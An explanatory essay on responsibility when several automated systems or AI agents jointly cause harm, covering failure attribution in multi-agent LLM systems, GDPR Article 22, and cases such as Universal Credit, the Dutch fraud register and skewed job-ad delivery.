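In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to tell who is morally responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. As *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts, Nissenbaum observed that the most obvious causes of a mishap often lie somewhere other than where the decisions were made. In many companies no single person is responsible for every decision about a piece of software. Separate groups of engineers write different parts of a system, which often depends on software from other organisations.

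The refused flat fits this description, since the platform issued the refusal but the mistakes happened elsewhere. Much of the problem of many hands is finding out who did what, and better records would help with that. Overdetermination remains a problem even with perfect records, because each of the three suppliers can still show that its own mistake did not change the result.

### Finding the AI agent that caused a failure

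Software developers face a similar question when several AI agents work together on a task and fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 systems whose agents used large language models. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures. The resulting dataset, Who&When, has become a common test for software that tries to do this automatically.

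The experts were looking for a "decisive error", which Zhang and colleagues define with a version of the but-for test. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusted to the correction. If several errors meet this test, the earliest counts as the decisive error.

This definition works well when the fraud flag feeds the credit score. Correcting the flag also changes the score, and the platform accepts the applicant, so the flag is the decisive error. The definition works badly when there are three separate mistakes. Adjusting only the later steps that depend on the corrected step leaves no decisive error. Correcting the later mistakes as well makes the mistake in whichever check ran first the decisive error, even though running first did not make it worse than the others.

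Automated methods have improved quickly on this test. Zhang and colleagues' best results in 2025 were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked newer models to find the error. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, first reorganised the records to show how agents passed information to one another.

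| Source and AI model | Records | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short records | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, long records | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, all records | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, 156 steps on average | 52.3% | 23.6% |

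Errors that researchers plant are much easier to find than those that occur naturally. The software trained in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) located the exact step of the error in 90.9% of failures with planted errors, but in 27.1% of naturally occurring failures from another dataset.

It also helps to check how each agent used the information it received. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Guo and colleagues' software tries to establish whether an agent introduced, repeated or repaired a mistake. Adding these findings improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on each of the four sets of failures they tested this on. An investigator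 would need to make the same distinction to separate the credit agency's own 2 points from the 2 it took over from the screening company.

Most of these figures are based on the assumption that every failure has one correct cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step they thought had caused a failure, without having to agree. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. When more than one answer was accepted as plausible, language models agreed with the experts much more closely than earlier tests had suggested. Some of the low scores therefore come from requiring a single answer where there isn't one.

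Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, assign degrees of responsibility instead of looking for a single culprit. Under their version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, two commands that would each have caused the harm alone both get a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Their software then reruns the incident to check each suspected cause. It also reports separately whether a participant had a duty, broke it, made a difference by breaking it and caused harm. It could therefore report that the screening company broke a duty but that the breach alone did not change the result. Du and Chen intend such findings to inform a legal judgment, not to replace it.

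Their method would suit the flat case better than a search for one decisive error, but it gives exact results only if all participants communicate through a shared record, each signs its messages, and every system gives the same result when rerun. The four companies do not meet these conditions. The other researchers also had a log of the whole task, whereas the applicant has only the four companies' replies, each describing its own part.

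### A single review of the whole refusal

A good objection to the argument so far is that the refusal is itself an automated decision, made by the platform as controller. The applicant can therefore contest the decision as a whole without proving that any one mistake was a but-for cause.

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the platform must also take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, and must be able to show that it complies. After the Belgian State ruling, it would struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming a supplier. So if the applicant describes all three mistakes in one letter, a single reviewer can correct them together, recalculate the score as 0 points and accept the application.

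The objection is right about the original example. Article 22(3) does not limit a challenge to one input. A platform that divided the applicant's letter among three reviewers and never combined their corrections would not really have reviewed the decision. Even if the letter mentioned only the flag, a reviewer who found that one of three results was wrong would have good reason to check the other two. The platform could also start each review from the corrected file with almost no extra effort.

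An applicant should therefore dispute every doubtful input they know about at the same time. But the objection assumes that there was a final decision about the applicant, that software made it, and that the platform can find out whether its inputs are correct.

### When the final decision is human

Suppose an employee reads the application and the three results, considers the applicant's references, and decides to refuse. If this is meaningful human involvement, the applicant has no right under Article 22(3) to contest the refusal. The duty of accuracy still requires the platform to correct its file, which might then show 0 points. But the platform can correct the file without reconsidering the refusal.

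If the employee did not draw strongly on any one supplier's output, the applicant may not be able to contest those outputs under Article 22 either. The applicant could then obtain three corrections without anyone having to make a new decision.

If the employee followed the total in nearly every case, a court could treat the total as the automated decision, and the objection would work again. The applicant's legal position is therefore weakest when the employee reviews cases carefully. Such an employee is also the most likely to reopen the case voluntarily on learning that all three results were wrong, but Article 22 gives the applicant no right to demand this.

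### When the platform cannot check its inputs

The objection is also weaker when the fraud flag is an input to the credit score. A careful reviewer can check the passport against the flag, remove the flag and still get 8, because the platform's file doesn't show that the flag contributed to the credit score. The applicant can't point out this link without knowing about it, and the agency's explanation of its score may arrive a month later.

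The duty to take "every reasonable step" could be read to include asking the agency for a new score whenever the platform corrects something that the agency might also have used. That seems a fair demand on a platform that makes money from combining other companies' data. But a new request would solve the problem only if the agency had already received the correction. Otherwise the agency would send the same score again, as in the 12 May example. The platform could then ask the agency to recalculate without the flag, but the GDPR does not clearly oblige a separate controller to do this at a customer's request.

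The duty is to take reasonable steps, so a platform may comply with it and still use a wrong score. How much it must do presumably depends on what it knows. A platform that has seen an agency repeat other companies' mistakes ten times has more reason to question that agency's next score than one that has never had a complaint. In either case, the reviewer can correct only mistakes that someone has been able to show them.

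### When nobody makes a final decision

Sometimes there isn't even a refusal to contest. Suppose a landlord lets a flat to the first person who sends all the necessary papers. The applicant is ready to send theirs as soon as the advert appears, but three automated systems delay them in turn, each by four hours. The bank's security software holds back a statement, an identity service puts the applicant in a slower queue, and an email filter holds the finished application.

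The applicant's papers arrived 12 hours after the advert appeared, but someone else had sent theirs after 7 hours and got the flat. Removing any one delay would have saved four hours and still left the applicant an hour late, so they would have got the flat only if at least two had been removed.

This case has the same structure as the one with the risk points, except that no company added up the delays. The landlord never rejected the applicant, and letting the flat to somebody else is hardly an automated decision about the applicant. The duty of accuracy doesn't help the applicant either, because none of the three systems used wrong data. Each delay may also have been a sensible precaution.

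*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. The report distinguishes this from cases where the records are incomplete or a decisive step exists but is hard to identify. Better record-keeping can help in those cases, but diffuse harm is attributable only to all the participating agents together.

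Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance who will be accountable, so that nobody has to find a single culprit afterwards. An organisation that runs all the agents can appoint someone. The bank, the identity service and the email provider have no such arrangement, and they are not joint controllers merely because their delays affected the same person. Even if the applicant complained to the bank and it abolished its security delay the next day, an applicant in the same position would still lose the next flat by an hour.

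## Evidence from linked and parallel systems

The refused flat is an invented example, but real systems have produced similar problems. In the UK's Universal Credit and the Dutch tax authority's fraud register, one organisation or department passed information to another that acted on it. In online job advertising, several organisations' choices combine into one result, while in automated hiring, many organisations separately give a person the same result. Article 22 played little part in any of these cases.

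### Two salaries in one month

Universal Credit is a UK benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recalculates each award every month using earnings figures from the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which gets them from employers. According to the privacy campaign group medConfidential (2020), employers must report pay electronically on or before payday, in a record of nearly 200 fields. The DWP's software then works out the payment, normally without anyone looking at it.

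The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) (*Johnson*) sets out the rules that connect these systems. For each monthly "assessment period", the DWP counts the earnings that HMRC reports to it in that period, or treats them as nil if HMRC reports nothing. The period starts on the day of the month when the person's entitlement began, which may be unrelated to their payday.

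Danielle Johnson, who worked in a school canteen, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. When the month ended on a weekend, her pay arrived early and fell into the previous period, so the software counted two salaries in one period and none in the next.

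This cost her money because of the work allowance, the amount a claimant with children can earn before the DWP reduces the benefit. In 2018 it was £192 a month for someone in Johnson's position, and the DWP deducted 63% of anything above it. An unused allowance did not carry over. Johnson earned £472 a month, so the deductions over two periods were as follows.

| | First period | Second period | Total deducted |
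|---|---|---|---|
| One salary in each period | 63% of £280 = £176.40 | 63% of £280 = £176.40 | £352.80 |
| Two salaries, then none | 63% of £752 = £473.76 | £0 | £473.76 |

An early payday therefore cost her £120.96, although her pay had not changed. A claimant with these dates had four periods without a salary in 2018, and so lost about £484 over the year. The payments also varied widely. Claire Woods, another claimant in the case, received £64.91 for a period with two salaries and £1,281.19 for one with none. She turned down a promotion because of the problem.

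The court found nothing inaccurate or late in the employers' reports. HMRC told employers to report the contractual payday even if they paid early. This would have solved the problem for some people, but perhaps not for those whose contracts promised payment on the last working day. Claimants could not easily avoid the problem themselves. Two of them asked their employers for a different payday, but the employers would not run a separate payroll for a few people. Woods closed her claim and started another, but her assessment dates stayed the same.

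Since there were no data to correct, Johnson, Woods and two other working mothers challenged the rules in court. They argued mainly that the rules were irrational and discriminatory, and they did not rely on data protection law. In 2019 a lower court interpreted the regulations as allowing the DWP to move a salary to the period it belonged to. The Court of Appeal rejected this interpretation in June 2020, partly because the calculation was meant to be automatic. The women still won, because the court held that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix the problem.

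The DWP had defended the rules by citing the cost of changing the software. One official said the system had already cost £1.3 billion and that rebuilding its calculator would cost at least many hundreds of millions more. Another estimated that a change would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a single case by hand would take an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose did not accept that the software could not be programmed to recognise two similar salaries at the end of a month, since the dates of weekends and most bank holidays are known years ahead. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants. Meers's academic note on the case, *Fatally upsetting the computer*, likewise treats the problem as an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design.

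In October 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) laid regulations before parliament that let it move a monthly salary to a different assessment period. When an MP asked about compensation for money already lost, the DWP's written answer, *Universal Credit* (2020), described what would happen "in future". Some claimants had to appeal over past months. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four decisions from 2020 and told the DWP to remake them lawfully. Each had awarded the claimant £0.00, and a lower tribunal had upheld them even after *Johnson* (Upper Tribunal, 2023).

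Human intervention under Article 22 would probably not have helped Johnson, because a reviewer would have had to apply the same regulation to the same accurate figures and would have reached the same result. She needed a court that could rule on the regulation itself, and the change that followed applied to everyone with the same problem.

### Disputing a wrong pay figure

Sometimes the pay figure is wrong or reaches the DWP at the wrong time. The consumer website MoneySavingExpert reports that errors linked to these pay reports affected about one in 18 working claimants in 2022. If an employer leaves out an employee's national insurance number, HMRC may need a few days to work out whose pay it is. The DWP initially uses the date it receives the report, so the delay can put the pay in the wrong assessment period.

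The Department for Work and Pensions has told parliament that 99.8% of employers' reports over a twelve-month period were correct. This may be consistent with the other figure, which counts people rather than reports. If 0.2% of reports are wrong and the errors are independent, somebody paid monthly has about a 2.4% chance of at least one wrong report in a year, and somebody paid weekly has about a 10% chance. A report with the right amount can also arrive late.

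In the Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code* (2023), Rosie Mears and Sophie Howes examine how claimants dispute such errors. The law lets the DWP change an award because of a new earnings figure without making a formal decision, so the claimant has no automatic right to appeal. They have to go through three steps:

1. They dispute the figure. The DWP must tell them that they can have a formal decision, and should provide it within 14 days.
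2. They ask the DWP to reconsider that decision. The law sets no deadline for its answer.
3. They appeal to an independent tribunal.

The DWP can use payslips and bank statements instead of HMRC's figure if it thinks the figure is wrong. If its own team cannot settle the dispute, it asks HMRC, which asks the employer.

The DWP's monthly payment notices tell claimants to go straight to the second step, asking for a reconsideration. Some claimants did so and were surprised when staff refused. One man brought a bank statement to show that he had not been paid in the month in question, and asked several times for a reconsideration. The official insisted on a "technical investigation" first and eventually told him to leave. A lone parent who was refused in the same way later won her appeal.

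In another case, from November 2022, a mother with a child under two received no Universal Credit for one period. HMRC confirmed that her earnings did not match the figure the DWP had used. Her employer thought a reset of its payroll system might have sent a cumulative total, but could not trace it. The DWP's helpline could only tell her that somebody would look into the dispute. After contacting all three organisations, she still did not know how to prove the mistake or how long it would take to correct.

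These accounts come from interviews and from cases that advisers reported, so they cannot show how often these problems happen. The DWP does not compile figures on how long the disputes take. But JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* describes similar confusion and adds that having to challenge a decision in stages wears claimants down.

Article 22 did come up here, but in research rather than in a court case. Mears and Howes argue that a change to an award without human involvement should count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the UK GDPR, as it stood in 2023. The DWP would then have to tell claimants in writing that software had made the decision. Their argument is a good one, because the regulators' guidelines list the denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect, and benefits law could exclude the change from its appeals system without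 settling what "decision" means in data protection law. SCHUFA would support a broad meaning, but it does not bind UK courts because the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU.

A right to human review would let claimants skip a confusing step, but the reviewer would still need evidence of what the employer had paid. HMRC and the DWP still divide responsibility for that figure. In a December 2025 answer to parliament, *Universal Credit* (Timms, 2025), a minister assigned HMRC the task of making sure that employers report accurately and on time, while the DWP has a process for correcting mistakes.

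### The Dutch fraud register

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst), which at the time also paid benefits for rent, healthcare and childcare, recorded suspected and proven fraud in a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). In its report *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) counted 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people, including children. The entries came from sources including anonymous tips, the police, municipalities and the Belastingdienst's fraud-detection algorithms.

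Many of the flags were wrong or out of date. When staff loaded the algorithms' results for income tax in bulk, they ticked the "fraud" box for everyone by default. An official said the team ended up correcting about 80% of these returns and had assumed the tick would have no consequences, but acknowledged that a mistake in a return is not necessarily fraud. If an investigation cleared someone, staff dealing with individuals and small businesses generally did not record this, and the suspicion stayed in the register.

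FSV had few automatic connections to other systems, so its flags spread mostly through officials, unlike the pay reports in Universal Credit. Officials looked names up by hand when they assessed tax returns and benefit claims, considered fines or collected debts. Some could see only that a person was in the register, not why, so they could not tell an unchecked tip from a proven case.

Several automated tools also used data from the register. Being listed in FSV counted as a risk factor in three models used to find problems in VAT returns, and in 2013 the Belastingdienst used FSV data to set up its risk model for benefits. Some people who asked to repay a debt in instalments or to settle it were refused automatically because they were listed.

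Information from the register also reached other public bodies. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter to parliament from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën), describes an investigation by the consultancy PwC. Four emails to outside parties contained extracts from FSV with 11,211 citizen service numbers, and another 532 passed on information about 851 people to recipients such as municipalities, the benefits agency UWV and the police. Later inquiries found a smaller total of 300 disclosures about 510 people. The recipients found no consequences for those people, and the Belastingdienst asked them to delete the information.

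Most people could not challenge their entry because they did not know about it. If a tip led the Belastingdienst to question someone's tax return, its letter might refer only to "our information". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that even an access request would not have revealed the entry. After journalists exposed the register in February 2020, people could ask to see their data, object to the answer and appeal, according to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. They could also report harm they thought the register had caused, but the Belastingdienst itself investigated those reports.

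The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister, as controller, 3.7 million euros (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). According to Tweede Kamer documents, the fine comprised 1 million euros for processing the data without a legal basis, 750,000 euros for inaccurate data, 750,000 euros for failing to define the register's purpose, 500,000 euros for poor security, 450,000 euros for involving the data protection officer too late, and 250,000 euros for keeping data too long.

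None of the fines was for breaching Article 22. If software refused the repayment plans, those refusals look like solely automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, because being unable to spread a debt can seriously affect someone. Where an official had consulted the register, whether Article 22 applied would have depended on what the official did with the flag in each case. The authority did not need to answer these questions, because the register had no legal basis and was therefore unlawful as a whole, whoever made the later decisions. Finding the register unlawful was an effective way to deal with an upstream system, though the fine itself did not reopen any refusals.

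### Article 22 after the register

The Belastingdienst still uses software to choose which tax returns to check, and the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has applied Article 22 directly to this practice. It first explained its view in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Selecting someone for a check may be lawful without a specific law, but only if a person is meaningfully involved before any significant consequences follow and the selection has no other significant automatic effects. The Belastingdienst must also look for discrimination beforehand and at regular intervals, and people must be able to find out about the selection.

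The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) reports that the Belastingdienst had more than 100 of these tools in use, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. The Belastingdienst told the regulator that humans were involved with over three quarters of them but not with almost 15%, and that it did not know for a few. It had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10%. In 40% of cases, the criteria for selecting people came from "general experience", which the regulator did not accept as an adequate justification.

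According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), the regulator could not establish from the available information whether the Belastingdienst's tools complied with Article 22, and it did not conclude that the Belastingdienst had breached the article. This is revealing five years after the FSV scandal, because an individual taxpayer has much less information than the regulator.

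In February 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens broadly approved the Belastingdienst's plan to test the tools, starting with the riskiest, which the Belastingdienst aims to finish by 31 December 2026. But the regulator's *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten* notes that the plan's list of terms did not define when a decision "significantly affects" somebody. The regulator considered a definition important for repeated follow-up checks and linked processes. One extra check of a tax return may be a small inconvenience, but the same flag might lead to a check every year or influence a decision about a benefit. The regulator and the Belastingdienst were still discussing the definition.

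Closing the FSV register also led the Belastingdienst to almost stop using tips and other signals about tax evasion, which nobody seems to have wanted. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observed this decline in a separate letter of advice.

### Who sees a job advert

A person can also miss out on a job without anyone refusing them, because they never see the advert. An employer that advertises on Facebook chooses the audience, text, picture and budget. Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an advert, its software runs an auction. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid, Facebook's estimate of how likely the user is to respond, and its rating of the advert's quality.

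*Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) tested what this system does when the employer makes no distinction between users. The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, using several pictures for each, and gave every advert the same audience and budget. Facebook reported the gender of the people who saw each advert but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's region indicated their race.

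The adverts still reached very different people. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies.

Further tests helped to explain the differences. Ali and colleagues made some pictures so transparent that people could not see them, but software could still read them. Facebook still showed adverts with stereotypically male pictures to more men, so its own analysis of the pictures must have played a part. Adverts with smaller budgets also reached fewer women, which fits the idea that other advertisers' bids make women more expensive to reach. The employer's picture, Facebook's predictions and competitors' bids can therefore all help keep an advert from women, even if nobody intends this.

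*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether differences in qualifications could account for the skew in Facebook's delivery of job adverts. It compared adverts for jobs that needed similar qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women. For example, delivery drivers for Domino's were mostly men, while those for Instacart were more often women. Facebook's delivery of the adverts followed the same pattern, which a difference in qualifications could not explain. The study found no such skew on LinkedIn, so skewed delivery is not an unavoidable feature of online job advertising.

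In the United States, the main legal result came from housing law. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to build a system to reduce differences between the audience an advertiser selects for a housing advert and the people who see it. Meta later extended the system to US adverts for jobs and credit.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job adverts. Later that year, the campaign group Global Witness and two French women's organisations complained to the French Defender of Rights (Défenseur des droits), which found that Facebook's system for distributing job adverts treated users differently according to sex and amounted to indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta correct this and gave it three months to report on what it had done. Meta disagreed with the decision.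 The Defender can publish its findings and make recommendations, but it cannot order a company to comply.

Both rulings were based on discrimination law rather than Article 22, which would have been much harder to use. The regulators' 2017 guidelines say that targeted advertising will often not affect people significantly, though it can in some circumstances. Missing a job advert seems more serious than missing an advert for shoes. But a woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job has no visible decision to contest, and she might not have got the job anyway. Campaigners could find evidence in the overall audience, which they could measure by buying adverts themselves. Discrimination law can use evidence about groups, so it didn't matter that no individual could prove what she had lost because of the software.

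### The same refusal from many employers

Someone who does see the adverts may apply to forty employers and be rejected by all of them. If the employers use similar software, they may all make the same mistake about the applicant, even though they haven't discussed the applicant with each other.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. They measure it by comparing the number of people every system fails with the number expected if the systems' errors were independent. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of those applicants. If they use identical software on the same information, all three will reject the same 20%, 25 times as many. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so none could discover the problem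 from its own records.

In experiments with US census data, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data tended to fail the same people more often. The results were less consistent for models that shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that process text, speech and images. Across 11 datasets, some people received a wrong result from every available system. Individual systems became more accurate over time, but this rarely helped the people who had received wrong results from all of them. In a separate test on images of skin conditions, the models' shared mistakes showed a racial disparity that was absent from the doctors' assessments.

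These studies show that separate systems can make the same mistakes, but not how many people have lost jobs or loans as a result. They did not follow real people from one employer or lender to the next, which would require data that companies rarely share.

More recent evidence concerns the language models that employers can use to screen CVs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Employers therefore cannot assume that buying from different suppliers will give a misjudged applicant an independent second chance.

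An American lawsuit shows how a rejected job applicant might challenge a company that supplies software to many employers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and says that all of them rejected him. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. Both rulings were preliminary, and the court had not decided whether the software discriminated. Article 22 did not apply because the case was brought under American law.

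In the EU, an applicant like Mobley would probably have to contest each refusal separately. Under SCHUFA, the applicant might be able to contest a shared supplier's score instead, unless the supplier was only the employers' processor. But if the employers use different models that happen to make the same mistake, there is no shared score to contest, and each employer could truthfully say that it chose its own software and made its own decision.

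## Other laws, pending reform and proposed remedies

Newer laws in the EU and the UK also give people rights over decisions that software makes or helps to make. How much they add for the flat applicant depends on whether they cover a decision that a human formally made, and whether the applicant can use them against anyone besides the company that sent the refusal.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

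Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) must explain some decisions that it bases on output from certain high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

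Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a human took the decision. It therefore covers decisions that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal excluded when it limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to decisions under Article 22. But it gives people no right to human review or to contest the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes creditworthiness checks, recruitment, public benefits, and pricing for life and health insurance. It does not mention letting flats, and its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The credit score is the most likely of the platform's three checks to count as high-risk.

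Even then, the applicant may struggle to find a company that owes the explanation. Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer". The credit agency runs the scoring system but can say that it made no decision, while the platform that made the decision can say that it only bought a score and never used the agency's system. In SCHUFA, the CJEU rejected the agency's argument under Article 22. A court could apply similar reasoning to Article 86, but that article is worded as if one organisation both uses the system and makes the decision.

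It is also unclear when the right in Article 86 starts to apply. In June 2026 Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents as simplification measures. The National Law Review reported in July that they postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028. Those duties are in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement and remedies, so the right has probably applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A deployer could argue, however, that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules in Chapter III apply.

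The deployer's reply is somewhat persuasive, because Article 86 depends on that classification. The third chapter also contains deployers' duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used to make or support a decision. So for more than a year, people may have a right to an explanation without anyone being required to tell them about that right.

### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive protects people who work through companies such as Uber, and most of its rules on software cover both employees and the self-employed. EU countries had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, workers there usually cannot enforce the directive against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

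The EU Platform Work Directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions about matters such as pay, access to work and the closing of accounts, so a company cannot avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The company must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to overrule it, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so.

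Under the directive, the drivers in the Uber cases would have been entitled to reasons and a review whatever the risk team in Kraków had done. Instead, they spent more than two years establishing that the team had not meaningfully decided anything. With the directive in force, they might still have had to prove that the team's decision was a formality to show that Uber had broken the rule requiring a human decision.

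If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing or discontinuing the software. Article 22(3) contains no equivalent duty to help other people affected by the same fault.

The directive covers some arrangements involving more than one company. If a platform hires drivers through a fleet company, those drivers must have the same level of protection as drivers who contract with the platform directly, and national law must make the two companies jointly liable where appropriate. The directive does not give drivers a similar claim against a supplier whose face-recognition software failed to recognise them. They would have to challenge the platform's decision instead, which is simpler for them but leaves the platform to deal with the supplier's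 error.

### Consumer credit

Suppose the applicant finds another flat and wants to borrow 1,800 euros for the deposit. The new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers them if the lender's creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing. They can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and its decision. When a lender refuses someone, it must tell them about this right.

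Because this law uses the word "involves", a borrower does not have to dispute how much the lender's employee considered. Nor does the borrower have to prove that the score played a determining role, which they would have to prove to claim Article 22 rights against the credit agency. This is the most useful of the new laws for consumer loans.

The directive still gives the right to a review against "the creditor", so the applicant cannot demand one from the credit agency. A lender that refuses credit after consulting a database must, without being asked, tell the applicant the result and identify the database, which helps the applicant find the agency. Under the GDPR, the applicant would have needed an access request to get this information. To have the agency's records corrected, the applicant must still use the GDPR.

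The directive would not have applied to the original flat, since an ordinary lease is not a credit agreement. Someone whose credit score contains a mistake can therefore have a right to human review when they apply to borrow the deposit, but not when an employee at a letting platform uses the same score to turn them down.

### Online platforms and defective products

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, applies when a platform removes someone's content or suspends their account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. If the letting platform closed the applicant's account because it thought they had uploaded a forged payslip, it would have to give reasons and disclose whether it had used automated means. The applicant would have at least six months to complain, and the platform could not decide the complaint solely by automated means.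 These complaint rules do not apply to small companies.

The complaint rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply when a platform closes an account, whether software or an employee made the decision. Unlike Article 22, the DSA also lets the applicant take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though the body's decision doesn't bind the platform. The DSA does not cover an ordinary refusal to rent someone a flat, and a successful complaint does not oblige other platforms that received the same fraud warning to restore the applicant's accounts.

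The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the other laws, it was written with connected systems in mind. A court must consider how a product can be expected to affect, or be affected by, other products used with it. The manufacturer of a faulty component may be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, and each liable company owes the full compensation. If the technology makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them under certain conditions.

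These rules would help the flat applicant, but the directive compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. If a heating controller and another company's sensor together start a fire, the tenant has a good claim against both manufacturers. But if two companies' software together keeps the applicant out of a flat, the lost flat and the cost of temporary accommodation are purely financial losses, which the directive does not cover, so the applicant would have to rely on other laws. The directive also does not treat information as a product, so the screening company could argue that it sold the platform a false statement rather than a defective program.

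The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove other claims about harm caused by AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK has kept the concept of a solely automated decision but relaxed the rules on making one. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR on 5 February 2026. They permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with stricter limits on those involving sensitive data.

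A letting platform in the UK can therefore let its software refuse applicants without their consent, a law that authorises it or a contract that makes automation necessary. It still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data, and it must give applicants information about the decision and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If its income check reveals an applicant's disability payments, the stricter limits apply.

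The UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Judging whether human involvement was meaningful requires considering how far the decision was reached through profiling. That could help an applicant whose reviewer saw only a score and two flags. The government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so it could decide whether a reviewer at the end of a chain must be able to check what suppliers send.

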